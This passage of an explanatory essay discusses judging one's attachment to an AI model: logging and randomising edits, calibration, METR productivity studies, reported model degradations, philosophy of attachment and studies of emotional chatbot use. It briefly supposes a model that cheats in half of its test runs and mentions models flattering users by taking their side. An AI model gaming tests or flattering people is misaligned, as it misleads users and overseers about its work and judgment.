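The log has to be quick enough to fill in that the editor can keep it up. The invented editor handles about 20 features a month and logs only those, not captions or stray questions. Filling in the first four fields before opening the model takes less than a minute, and the editor adds the time and outcome when the draft is finished. Once a month, the editor also adds any errors that readers or colleagues have reported. If the editor forgets an entry, it's better to leave a gap than to reconstruct the prediction after seeing the result.

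### Assigning drafts at random

If the editor chooses which model gets each draft, the log may mostly reflect those choices. Suppose models A and B are equally good, each succeeding on 80% of profiles and 40% of investigations. If the editor gives A 15 profiles and five investigations, and B the reverse, A will succeed on average with 14 of its 20 drafts (70%) and B with ten (50%). If the editor instead trusts only A with the hardest work, the log can make A look worse than B.

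Tossing a coin to choose the model for each draft prevents this. The editor should write down the task and a prediction for each model before the toss, so that the outcome of the toss can't influence the predictions. The result of the edit counts for the model that the coin chose, even if the editor gives up on that edit and finishes with the other model. Otherwise B's worst failures would be missing from its record.

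Comparing models this way is slow, because they edit different drafts and some drafts are harder than others. If A's true success rate were 80% and B's 60%, the editor would need about 80 drafts per model for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. At 20 features a month, that would take eight months, and one of the companies might have replaced its model by then. A blind comparison would show sooner which model's edits the editor prefers, so the log is more useful for what that comparison doesn't cover.

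### Why memory isn't enough

An editor who is sure that model A saves time still has reason to record the minutes. The best evidence against relying on that feeling comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 experienced programmers completed 246 real tasks on large software projects that they had known for five years on average. The programmers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether they could use AI on it, using a simulated coin toss for nearly all the tasks.

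| Source of the figure | Change in completion time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Programmers' forecasts before the tasks | −24% |
| Programmers' estimates after the study | −20% |
| Forecasts by economists | −39% |
| Forecasts by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Recorded times | +19% |

The programmers felt faster with AI, but they were slower. The plausible range for the slowdown is 2% to 39%, and even a 2% slowdown is far from the speedup they believed they had.

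The programmers who misjudged AI's overall effect also reported the task times that contradicted them. Noting how long one task took is fairly easy. To judge the overall effect from memory, they had to imagine how long the same tasks would have taken the other way, and nobody did any task both with and without AI. The invented editor has the same difficulty, having never seen how long last month's features would have taken with B.

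The programmers knew roughly which tasks would take longest, and were wrong only about how AI would affect the time. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. The forecasts also helped measure difficulty. Tasks with AI took 34% longer in the raw figures, but they were also slightly harder by the programmers' own forecasts, and adjusting for this reduced the figure to 19%. The editor's estimate of three hours' work by hand could serve the same purpose.

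It isn't clear why the programmers felt faster. Some said the work took less effort with AI, which people could easily mistake for speed. Screen recordings show that with AI they spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing requests, waiting and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

The slowdown result is now dated, since the programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet between February and June 2025. They also worked on projects they knew unusually well, and the trial compared working with AI to working without it, not one model to another. It is still relevant to judging a preference because it showed that people can use a tool for many hours and still be wrong about whether it saves them time.

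### What METR found later

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time (plausibly between 38% less and 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (plausibly between 15% less and 9% more). Both estimates are therefore compatible with no change. METR thinks AI probably sped up programmers more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier, but considers these figures very weak evidence of how much more.

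The experiment ran into trouble because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, although a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One programmer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. Others ran several AI agents at once and couldn't say how long any single task had taken. The experiment probably understates AI's benefit because people held back the tasks on which they expected it to help most.

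An editor who is fond of model A could bias the log by quietly keeping a favorite writer's draft out of the coin toss that assigns drafts to models, in case it went to B. The remedy is to toss for every draft, or to record each exception and the reason for it.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked separately about the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of value were only 1.4 to 2 times as high as without it, depending on how METR phrased the question. The two can differ because AI makes it quick to do things that weren't worth doing before. METR gives the example of a researcher who builds an interactive dashboard that would once have taken far longer but isn't very important to the project. Someone who logged only the time saved would record the dashboard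 as a large gain.

These answers may still be too high. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value, possibly because they knew how wrong the programmers in the first trial had been. METR could check the claims of two of the seven people who reported the largest gains against their public work, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may not be typical.

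Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from the amount of code that people at Anthropic produced rather than from self-reports. They merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa estimates that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' effective output, if each line of code is as good as before. Others at METR disagree. The later work makes it likely that AI now speeds up many programmers whom the tools of early 2025 would have slowed down, but the size of the gain is still disputed.

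### Checking the editor's confidence

Calibration is how closely a person's confidence matches how often they are right. Suppose an editor gives each of model A's next 20 edits an 80% chance of needing no rework, and 12 need none. If the editor were well calibrated, the number would be about 16.

The Brier score puts a number on the error. It counts a success as 1 and a failure as 0, and averages the squared gaps between predictions and outcomes, so lower is better. Each success here adds (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04, and each failure adds (0 − 0.8)², or 0.64:

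(12 × 0.04 + 8 × 0.64) / 20 = 0.28.

The editor would have scored 0.24 by saying 60% every time, and 0.25 by saying 50% every time, which takes no knowledge of editing or AI. The editor's confidence in A therefore made the predictions less accurate than always saying 50%, at least on these drafts.

For someone who always predicts the same probability *q*, when the share of successes turns out to be *s*, the score equals

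(*q* − *s*)² + *s*(1 − *s*).

When *s* is 0.6, the second part is 0.24, which no constant prediction can reduce. The first part, 0.04, comes from the editor's overconfidence. The formula also shows why the Brier score rewards honesty: if the editor believes that A has a 60% chance, stating any other number makes the expected score worse. Becker and colleagues paid their outside experts by a similar squared-error rule, but the payment couldn't fall below zero. They note that, because of this floor, an expert's most profitable answer wasn't necessarily an honest one.

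Bad luck is a possible but weak explanation, because if A's true success rate were 80%, it would succeed on 12 or fewer of 20 edits only about 3% of the time. The editor should lower the next prediction to around 60%, with the exact figure depending on what the original 80% was based on. If it was only an impression, a uniform prior gives (12 + 1)/(20 + 2), or 59%. If the editor had good records of ten earlier edits, eight of them successful, the combined total is 20 successes in 30, or 67%.

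After that, the editor can try to predict which edits will fail. Suppose the edits succeeded on nine of the ten profiles but only three of the ten investigations. Predictions of 90% for profiles and 30% for investigations would have scored 0.15, much better than a constant 60%. Such patterns are easy to find afterwards, so the editor should test the new predictions on the next 20 drafts before relying on them. If they are still accurate, the editor will know which drafts to check closely, which is more useful than an overall rating of A.

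Model B might have succeeded on even fewer of the same drafts, so none of this favors it. The editor's predictions for B matter too. An editor who expects A to succeed 80% of the time and B 50% is predicting a gap of 30 points, and can compare that with the gap in the log. The programmers in METR's first trial misjudged this kind of gap, even though they were fairly good at ranking tasks by length.

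### When a model seems to have gotten worse

Users often complain that a company has quietly made their favorite model worse. Suppose that the invented editor's log shows 18 successes in 30 for model A from January to March, and 12 in 30 from April to June. A fall from 60% to 40% would alarm most people. The two-proportion z-test compares it with what chance would produce if A's success rate had stayed the same. Over both periods, A succeeded on 30 of 60 edits, or half, so

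*z* = (0.60 − 0.40) / √(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/30 + 1/30)) ≈ 1.55.

This gives a p-value of about 0.12. Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to small samples, gives about 0.20. The log is therefore some reason to suspect a decline, but it neither establishes one nor rules one out. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 60% to 40%, the editor would need nearly 100 edits in each period.

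Chance can also produce many sincere complaints about a model that hasn't changed. If 10,000 people kept logs like this one and the model's true success rate stayed at 50%, about 780 of them would see a fall of at least six successes. They would have more reason to post about their results than people whose results stayed the same or improved.

When users complained in 2023 that GPT-4 was getting worse, OpenAI's Peter Welinder replied that each new version was smarter than the last. He suggested that people who use a model heavily start to notice faults they had missed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI: "No, we haven't made GPT-4 dumber"*. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) then seemed to prove the users right. It found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling whether a number is prime had fallen from 84% in the March version to 51% in the June version.

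An early version of that test used only prime numbers. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critical reply, reports results for 500 numbers that weren't prime. The March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "not prime", so on a test of only primes, this change looked like a large drop in accuracy. Chen and colleagues' 84% and 51% come from a later set of 1,000 numbers, half of them not prime. That set included easy cases such as even numbers, which the reply had left out, and this may be why the March version did so much better on it.

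Much of the remaining fall came from the June version's failure to follow one instruction. Chen and colleagues had told both versions to reason step by step, but the June version usually gave only an answer. Without the instruction, the March version scored only 60% and the June version 51%. Meanwhile, GPT-3.5 improved on the same task from 50% to 76%.

The reply concludes that GPT-4's behavior had changed but that nothing in the paper showed a loss of ability. That seems right, though as the reply acknowledges, it doesn't help much if a saved prompt has stopped working. Random variation can't explain all of the change. On another math task, 68% of GPT-4's answers differed between March and June, whereas Chen and colleagues found that the same version gave a different answer in only 2.8% and 7.0% of repeats. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, OpenAI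 conceded that performance on some tasks might have gotten worse while most measures improved.

In 2025, users who complained about Claude were right. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) confirms that a bug worsened some of Claude Sonnet 4's answers from August 5 to September 4. The company eventually found three bugs. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that one sent requests to the wrong servers and affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. Another corrupted the output, and the third was in the software that prepares the model to run on Google's chips.

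The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that some users had suspected Anthropic of throttling Claude to save computing power. Anthropic denied ever reducing quality because of demand. If the denial is true, these users noticed a real decline but misidentified its cause, which they had no way of observing.

Anthropic's own tests had missed the problem. Willison's *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues* quotes the company's explanation that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A personal log would probably have missed it too. If a bug spoiled 16% of the invented editor's edits for three months, a success rate of 60% would fall to about 50%, and confirming the drop would take nearly 400 edits in each period. However, Anthropic credited detailed user reports with helping it find the bugs. A log helps in writing such a report because it records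 the date, version and task, and it helps more if the editor has also saved the output.

In autumn 2025, users said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had declined since mid-September. OpenAI investigated and found no single large cause (*Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, 2025). Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that could make the agent switch languages mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. OpenAI also found that users had connected more tools to Codex over time, and that performance fell when it had to summarize a long conversation repeatedly to make room. By the company's account, the complaints about the model were mostly a false alarm, but some users were probably getting worse results because of how they had come to use it.

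**Claude Code in 2026.** In March and April 2026 it was the turn of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reported on the complaints on April 14. Nine days later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* confirmed that three changes had made results worse:

- On March 4 the company lowered the default for how much effort Claude puts into an answer, to reduce waiting times. It reversed this on April 7.
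- On March 26 it introduced a bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. It fixed this on April 10.
- On April 16 it added an instruction to keep answers short. This lowered scores on one test by 3%, and the company removed it on April 20.

The models themselves hadn't changed, and developers using them through the API were unaffected. Anthropic says the complaints were hard to distinguish at first from normal variation in feedback. The lower effort setting would have been the easiest change for users to spot, because Claude Code displayed a notice about it. Someone who logged settings as well as the model's name could have compared results before and after March 4 and switched back to high effort.

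The invented editor can investigate a suspected decline much faster by keeping ten old drafts, along with the exact instructions and A's original edits. When A seems worse, a colleague collects new edits of the same drafts with the same instructions and settings, in new chats with memory off, and mixes them with the old ones. The editor judges each pair without knowing which edit is older. Since the drafts are the same, harder assignments can't explain a difference. If the old edits win nine times out of ten, something in the assistant has probably changed, and the editor has examples to send to the company. If they win only five or six times, a small decline is still possible because ten drafts are too few to rule it out, but the editor should also consider whether recent drafts have been harder, chats have grown longer, or expectations have risen.

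## Judging an attachment that the tests leave standing

Suppose the editor repeats the blind comparison with 50 new passages and each model wins 25. Model A's true win rate is probably between 37% and 63%, and the log shows no difference between the models in corrections or later errors. The editor stops claiming that A edits better but still doesn't want to switch.

If the models are equally good, staying with A is reasonable, because the editor would gain nothing from spending two days rebuilding for model B. Staying is harder to justify if B is somewhat better. If B saved ten minutes of corrections on each of the editor's 20 features a month, it would save three hours and 20 minutes a month and make up the two eight-hour days in about five months. An editor who expects to use B for much longer than that and still prefers A needs a reason other than the work of switching.

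### Cohen's defense of keeping what one has

The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought that such a preference could be reasonable. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias towards keeping something valuable even when something more valuable could replace it. He gives three grounds:

- **Particular value.** People can value a thing as the particular thing it is, and not only for how much value it contains.
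- **Personal value.** People can value a thing because of its special relation to them.
- **Accepting the given.** People shouldn't treat everything in their lives as open to improvement.

Particular value gives the editor little reason to stay with A. Cohen objects to destroying a valuable thing to create a slightly better one, but an editor who moves to B destroys nothing, because the company keeps running A for everyone else. His objection applies better to a company that retires a model, though less strongly if the company preserves the weights.

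Personal value fits the editor's case better. *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (Quigley, 2024) describes Cohen's attachment to a pencil eraser that he didn't think especially valuable. The editor had model A, not B, for company through a hard year, and that would be true even if B were better at editing.

One objection is that this requires no special bias. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) argues that historical significance can be part of a thing's value, which would explain many of Cohen's examples. On that view, the shared history makes A more valuable to the editor, so keeping A needn't mean choosing the less valuable model. The editor can accept either explanation, but shouldn't count the history both as part of A's value and as a separate reason to keep it.

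Quigley describes another objection, from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler. A painter can love particular paintings and still destroy one of her own to make another that she knows will be worse. Valuing particular things therefore doesn't explain why existing ones should take priority over new ones. Quigley answers that people become attached to things by giving them time and attention, and that breaking an attachment hurts. This is a reason to favor a thing someone is attached to over one nobody is attached to.

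Quigley disputes the idea that people would be better off without such attachments, arguing that someone who is always looking for improvements is likely to be less happy than someone who can be content. Quigley's example is a person ready at any moment to leave their spouse for someone similar but slightly better. The example also suggests a limit, since nobody should put up with too many faults in a spouse.

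Quigley's account also makes sense of the campaign to bring back GPT-4o. People's attachment to something fades gradually after it is gone, so for a time they can have a reason to want the original back, even if that means giving up its replacement. That reason weakens as they become attached to the replacement.

None of this determines how much quality the editor should give up to keep A. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, quotes Cohen's warning that he won't say "to what extent our practice should honour the truth" he is defending. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the book containing the essay, also describes the bias as not absolute. The editor has to decide whether keeping A is worth more than three hours a month.

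Cohen's argument is about replacing one thing with another, but the editor may not have to replace A. The editor could give the drafts to B and go on talking to A in the evenings. This would lose something if part of the attachment comes from working together. Still, an editor's fondness for a model doesn't seem a good reason for writers to get worse edits.

### The reversal test

Cohen's argument could also give people an excuse for mere habit. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) propose a way to detect status quo bias. They write mainly about whether to enhance human intelligence, but say the test also works for individuals' decisions about their own interests.

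In this test, someone who thinks that changing a quantity in one direction would be bad considers changing it in the opposite direction. If they think that would be bad too, they should be able to say what makes the present level better than both a higher and a lower one. Someone who has no answer may be biased. The reasoning is that few of a quantity's many possible values are best, so it would be surprising if the current one happened to be among them.

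The editor first has to choose a quantity on which the models differ, since "A or B" is not a quantity. Suppose the editor objects that B's comments contain less encouragement. If the editor would also like A to be more encouraging than it is now, the editor simply likes encouragement, and the test gives no sign of bias. If not, the editor has to explain why A's current level is the right one. "I tried several models and chose A partly for its manner" is a good answer, because it explains why A's level matches the editor's preference. "I'm used to it" is a weaker answer, since the editor might get used to a different level within weeks.

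Bostrom and Ord also propose a double reversal test, which the editor can apply by imagining two updates. First, the company makes A less encouraging, and the editor restores the original level with a saved instruction. Later, the company reverses its update, and because the instruction is still there, A becomes more encouraging than ever before. If the editor would keep the instruction, more encouragement was probably an improvement, but if the editor would delete it, the preference for the original level looks genuine.

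The time or money needed to switch is a legitimate answer to the simple test. Bostrom and Ord say the United States might reasonably keep its customary units even if the metric system is better, because changing would be so expensive. They add that people easily exaggerate this burden, which comes only once, while the benefits of an improvement can be permanent. That reply is weaker for AI models, because the benefits last only as long as the model does. The editor has time to recover the two days if B will be available for another year, but not if the company will withdraw it in four months. If A is about to be withdrawn, the editor will have to switch to something anyway, so the two days are no longer a reason to stay.

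The reversal test can't show that an attachment is a mistake. Bostrom and Ord describe an experiment in which students randomly received either a decorated mug or a chocolate bar. When offered a swap, about 90% kept what they had. The students may have been biased, but Bostrom and Ord suggest they may instead have become attached to their gifts, which could be "a brute fact about human emotions" and not irrational. The test can therefore challenge the editor's belief that A's manner is best for the work, but not the statement "I would miss it."

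### Whether loyalty can justify a favorable belief

The editor might try to defend the belief that A edits better by calling it a form of loyalty. The philosophers Sarah Stroud and Simon Keller have argued that friendship can call for more favorable beliefs about a friend than the evidence supports, a view known as epistemic partialism.

In *Friendship and Epistemic Norms*, Kawall (2013) discusses an example from Keller and one from Stroud. In Keller's example, Eric is a regular at a café where most of the poetry is bad, and his friend Rebecca is going to read hers. Keller thinks that Eric, as a good friend, shouldn't expect her poems to be awful. He should listen for their strengths, and he may end up thinking well of poems he would have dismissed from a stranger. In Stroud's example, someone tells you that your friend Sam slept with a person and then ignored their calls, knowingly breaking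 their heart. Stroud thinks you should question the story more closely than usual and look harder for a kinder interpretation. Neither philosopher asks friends to ignore the evidence, and Keller allows that Eric may still decide the poems are no good.

*Epistemic Partialism* (Mason, 2023) sets out the main arguments for this view. Friendship depends partly on esteem, so keeping a friend may require protecting one's good opinion of them. People also expect friends to defend them in public, and it would be strange to do so while privately believing the worst. In Stroud's words, a good friend will "actually believe your own spin". Keller adds that a friend's good opinion can encourage us. *Belief for Someone Else's Sake* (Keller, 2018) argues that we sometimes have reason to adjust our beliefs for a friend's benefit, because other people's beliefs about us affect our well-being.

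Mason also describes four objections. Friendship isn't evidence, so it seems the wrong kind of reason to believe a poem is good. A general habit of thinking well of friends would make it harder to notice when they are struggling or need honest advice. Hope and trust can express loyalty without a biased belief. And people want their friends to know them as they are.

Kawall argues that much of what looks like bias is only a difference in attention. When a whisky drinker and a beer drinker walk into a pub, they notice different bottles, and both form true beliefs. Eric may likewise notice an original metaphor in Rebecca's poem that he would have missed in a stranger's. His judgment would be unreliable if he noticed ten strengths and no faults in her poem, but five of each in the same poem by a stranger. Kawall also criticizes the psychological research that Stroud cites on the benefits of "positive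 illusions" about a partner. The researchers compared people's ratings of their partners with the partners' ratings of themselves, so an accurate high rating of a partner with low self-esteem would count as an illusion.

Kawall's reply covers most of what people want from a loyal friend, though perhaps not Keller's point that a friend may benefit from being believed in. Even if Keller is right about friends, his argument doesn't extend to a model, because it requires the belief to benefit the friend, and nobody knows whether a model has any well-being. Even if A does, it receives only the editor's messages, not the editor's private opinion of its editing, and the editor can be courteous in those messages without overrating A's work.

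Stroud's argument from esteem extends a little further, because a user may need to think highly of a model to stay attached to it. But that belief serves the user and may harm other people. If the editor trusts A too much to check its dates, the errors affect the magazine's writers and readers.

*Reframing Epistemic Partiality* discusses a student, Mateo, who has evidence that his friend Shelby cheated on an exam but feels he owes it to her to believe she didn't. A user who reads that a favorite model cheats in half of its test runs might feel a similar loyalty. But the user can check the model's work without wronging anyone, whatever Mateo owes Shelby.

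Long acquaintance can still give a user insight. Mason cites Troy Jollimore's view that love carries a risk of error but also lets people see value in someone that others miss. The editor may have noticed that A is tactful with nervous writers, which the blind comparison didn't measure. The editor can check this by describing what tact would look like in an edit, adding it to the criterion and running a new test. Until then, the editor can say without contradiction that they value A and that, as far as they can tell, it edits no better than B.

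### The OpenAI and MIT studies

An attachment that involves no false beliefs can still be bad for the person who has it. In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies of emotional use of ChatGPT.

The first, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), looked at ordinary use. The researchers used software to search more than three million conversations for signs of emotion, such as seeking support or expressing affection. They concentrated on "power users", people who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode on at least one day. About 6,000 of them spoke mostly English. For most of the signs, the majority of these users showed them rarely or never, often in fewer than 1% of their conversations. The signs were common in the top tenth of users, and for a few people they appeared in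 more than half of conversations.

Phang and colleagues also received 4,076 survey responses. Only a minority of respondents considered ChatGPT a friend, even among power users. Power users reported slightly more distress than others when the model's voice or personality changed. Over the study period, most power users' behavior changed little, while small groups became more or less emotional in their conversations. The researchers couldn't tell from the data whether the model or events in people's lives had caused these changes.

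In the second study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked people to use GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 finished.

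On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but socializing slightly less. Neither change can be attributed to the chatbot, because the trial had no group that went without one, and the time of year could have affected both. Participants who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, socialized less, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use.

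This last result is the most worrying, but the researchers didn't randomly assign how long people used the chatbot. People who socialized less at the start used it slightly more (a correlation of −0.09), so socializing less may be partly a cause of heavier use. The correlation between time spent and the change in socializing was −0.22, so time accounted for less than 5% of the variation in that change. Average use was only 5.3 minutes a day and the heaviest user averaged under 28, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a companion for hours.

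After controlling for time spent with the chatbot, people assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent than people who chose their own. Among heavier users, non-personal topics were associated with more dependence. Fang and colleagues suggest that some people come to rely on a chatbot for decisions and problem-solving, but they didn't test this. A user who never confides in a model may still become dependent on it.

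### Evidence since 2025

Guingrich and Graziano's trial compared people who used Replika with people who played word games instead, a comparison group that Fang's trial lacked. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that Replika had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships, and that four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming. This is good evidence against the idea that ten minutes a day with a companion harms most people, but weaker evidence about people who already love one.

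Other research is less reassuring. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being through less human interaction, though prediction doesn't establish cause. The title of Zhao and colleagues' 2026 paper, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, is a causal claim. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites work that may partly reconcile these findings. Talking to a companion can relieve loneliness for a while, especially if the user feels heard, but continued use can draw people further from the relationships they lack.

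The same person can also benefit from an attachment and be dependent on it. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites research by Liu and colleagues that identified a group of "satisfied dependents", who were less lonely than other users but scored higher for problematic use. *The User-In-Context Framework* cites a survey in which attachment was associated with greater well-being but a less clear sense of self. Feeling better therefore doesn't prove that an attachment is harmless, and people with high dependence scores aren't necessarily unhappy.

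### Relying on a company and on its advice

An attached user also depends on a company that can change or withdraw the model, and many people have grieved when a company did so. The user can't prevent this by being careful and can only prepare for it.

Deference to the model's advice is easier to control. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes participants who came to depend on a companion's advice after the companion had repeatedly supported them. But a model's skill at comforting someone is not evidence that its advice about a contract or a medicine is right. Agreement makes the problem worse, since people in Cheng's experiments trusted a model's capability more after it had taken their side in a quarrel.

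Suppose three of the invented editor's 12 conversations without a task were about whether to quit the magazine. Model A has only the information the editor gave it, perhaps late at night after a bad day. Before resigning, the editor should check any claims about pay or notice periods and talk to someone who knows the magazine. Asking A for the best case against quitting is also worthwhile, but it doesn't replace that conversation.

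### The case for attached users

Critics of attached users often overlook what the users gain. In a Heidelberg University essay on the loss of GPT-4o, Xiangyi Lin describes GPT-5 supporters who dismissed its critics as people who didn't use ChatGPT for "real work" or were too lonely and unloved to find human company. Altman said some users wanted a "yes man". Lin objects that this treats ordinary emotions as an illness for the company to correct, and finds it ironic that Altman warned against these relationships while controlling access to them.

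People describe substantial benefits. One neurodivergent user wrote that it could be "transformative" to have a space that adapted to their brain instead of making them adapt to other people's norms. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) found that people often turned to AI when they were lonely or when their existing support wasn't enough. They found the conversations meaningful even though they knew the AI was artificial, so attached users aren't necessarily confused about what they are talking to.

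Dismissing these users is also bad reasoning. A lonely person can judge a model's tone correctly, and Surge's blind test partly supported the complaint that GPT-5 was colder. Someone awake at three in the morning may realistically have nobody else to talk to.

However, a benefit of having a chatbot isn't always a reason to keep a particular one. Any chatbot can respond "at any moment", though one user quoted by Lin said that only GPT-4o could. Lin argues more convincingly that even a fresh copy of GPT-4o wouldn't have been a substitute, because the relationship lay in a shared history. Cohen called this kind of reason personal value. Lin also acknowledges the danger that companions who never tire or ask for anything may change what people expect from one another.

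### Questions to ask and what to do next

These questions are not a clinical test, but they can help to separate an attachment worth keeping from one to loosen.

| Question | Suggests keeping it | Suggests loosening it |
|---|---|---|
| Can you say what you value without contradicting the tests? | "I enjoy its company, though B edits just as well." | You find a reason to reject every test it loses. |
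| Who pays for your preference? | You do, and you know roughly how much. | Your colleagues, readers or family do. |
| Do you see other people as often as a year ago? | Yes, or the change has another cause. | No, and the model has taken up that time. |
| What happens before a serious decision? | You check the facts and talk to someone. | The model's answer settles it. |
| What would you do if it closed in two weeks? | You would be sad, but you have a plan. | You can't see how you would cope. |

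The questions about other people and serious decisions matter most, because those are where an attachment can do lasting damage. Sadness at the thought of losing a model isn't a warning sign by itself, since people also grieve for things they were right to love.

**If the attachment seems reasonable,** you can keep the model without apologizing for it, though another model is the better choice for work where the difference matters to other people. It helps to decide how much time or money the preference is worth to you, and to reconsider if it starts to take more. It also helps to save your instructions and the conversations you care about outside the app, and to choose a second model before you need one.

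If the editor's attachment to A passes the tests, it makes sense to stop comparing. Quigley points out that people can't get the contentment of accepting what they have while constantly weighing it against alternatives. The editor could test again when A's version or the work changes, and ignore most new releases in between.

**If the attachment needs loosening,** it makes sense to start with whatever is doing the most harm. Someone who lets the model make decisions can take the next one to a person first. Someone who has stopped seeing friends could arrange to see one at the time they usually talk to the model, because using it less won't restore the friendships. It may also help to turn off memory and ask the model for a plainer manner. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who used the colder versions were less sad when the conversations ended, although the trial didn't test whether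 a colder manner loosens an existing bond.

Choosing the date of a break is probably better than waiting for the company to choose it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found closure more common among people who had made the break themselves, though those people may have been less attached to begin with. Someone who relies on a model to get through a crisis should find other support before giving up the model. Anyone with thoughts of self-harm should contact a doctor or a crisis line immediately.

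The invented editor sees friends as often as before and has a plan for losing A, but has told nobody about wanting to quit the magazine. The editor gives the drafts to B, keeps A for the evenings, and calls a former colleague about the job.
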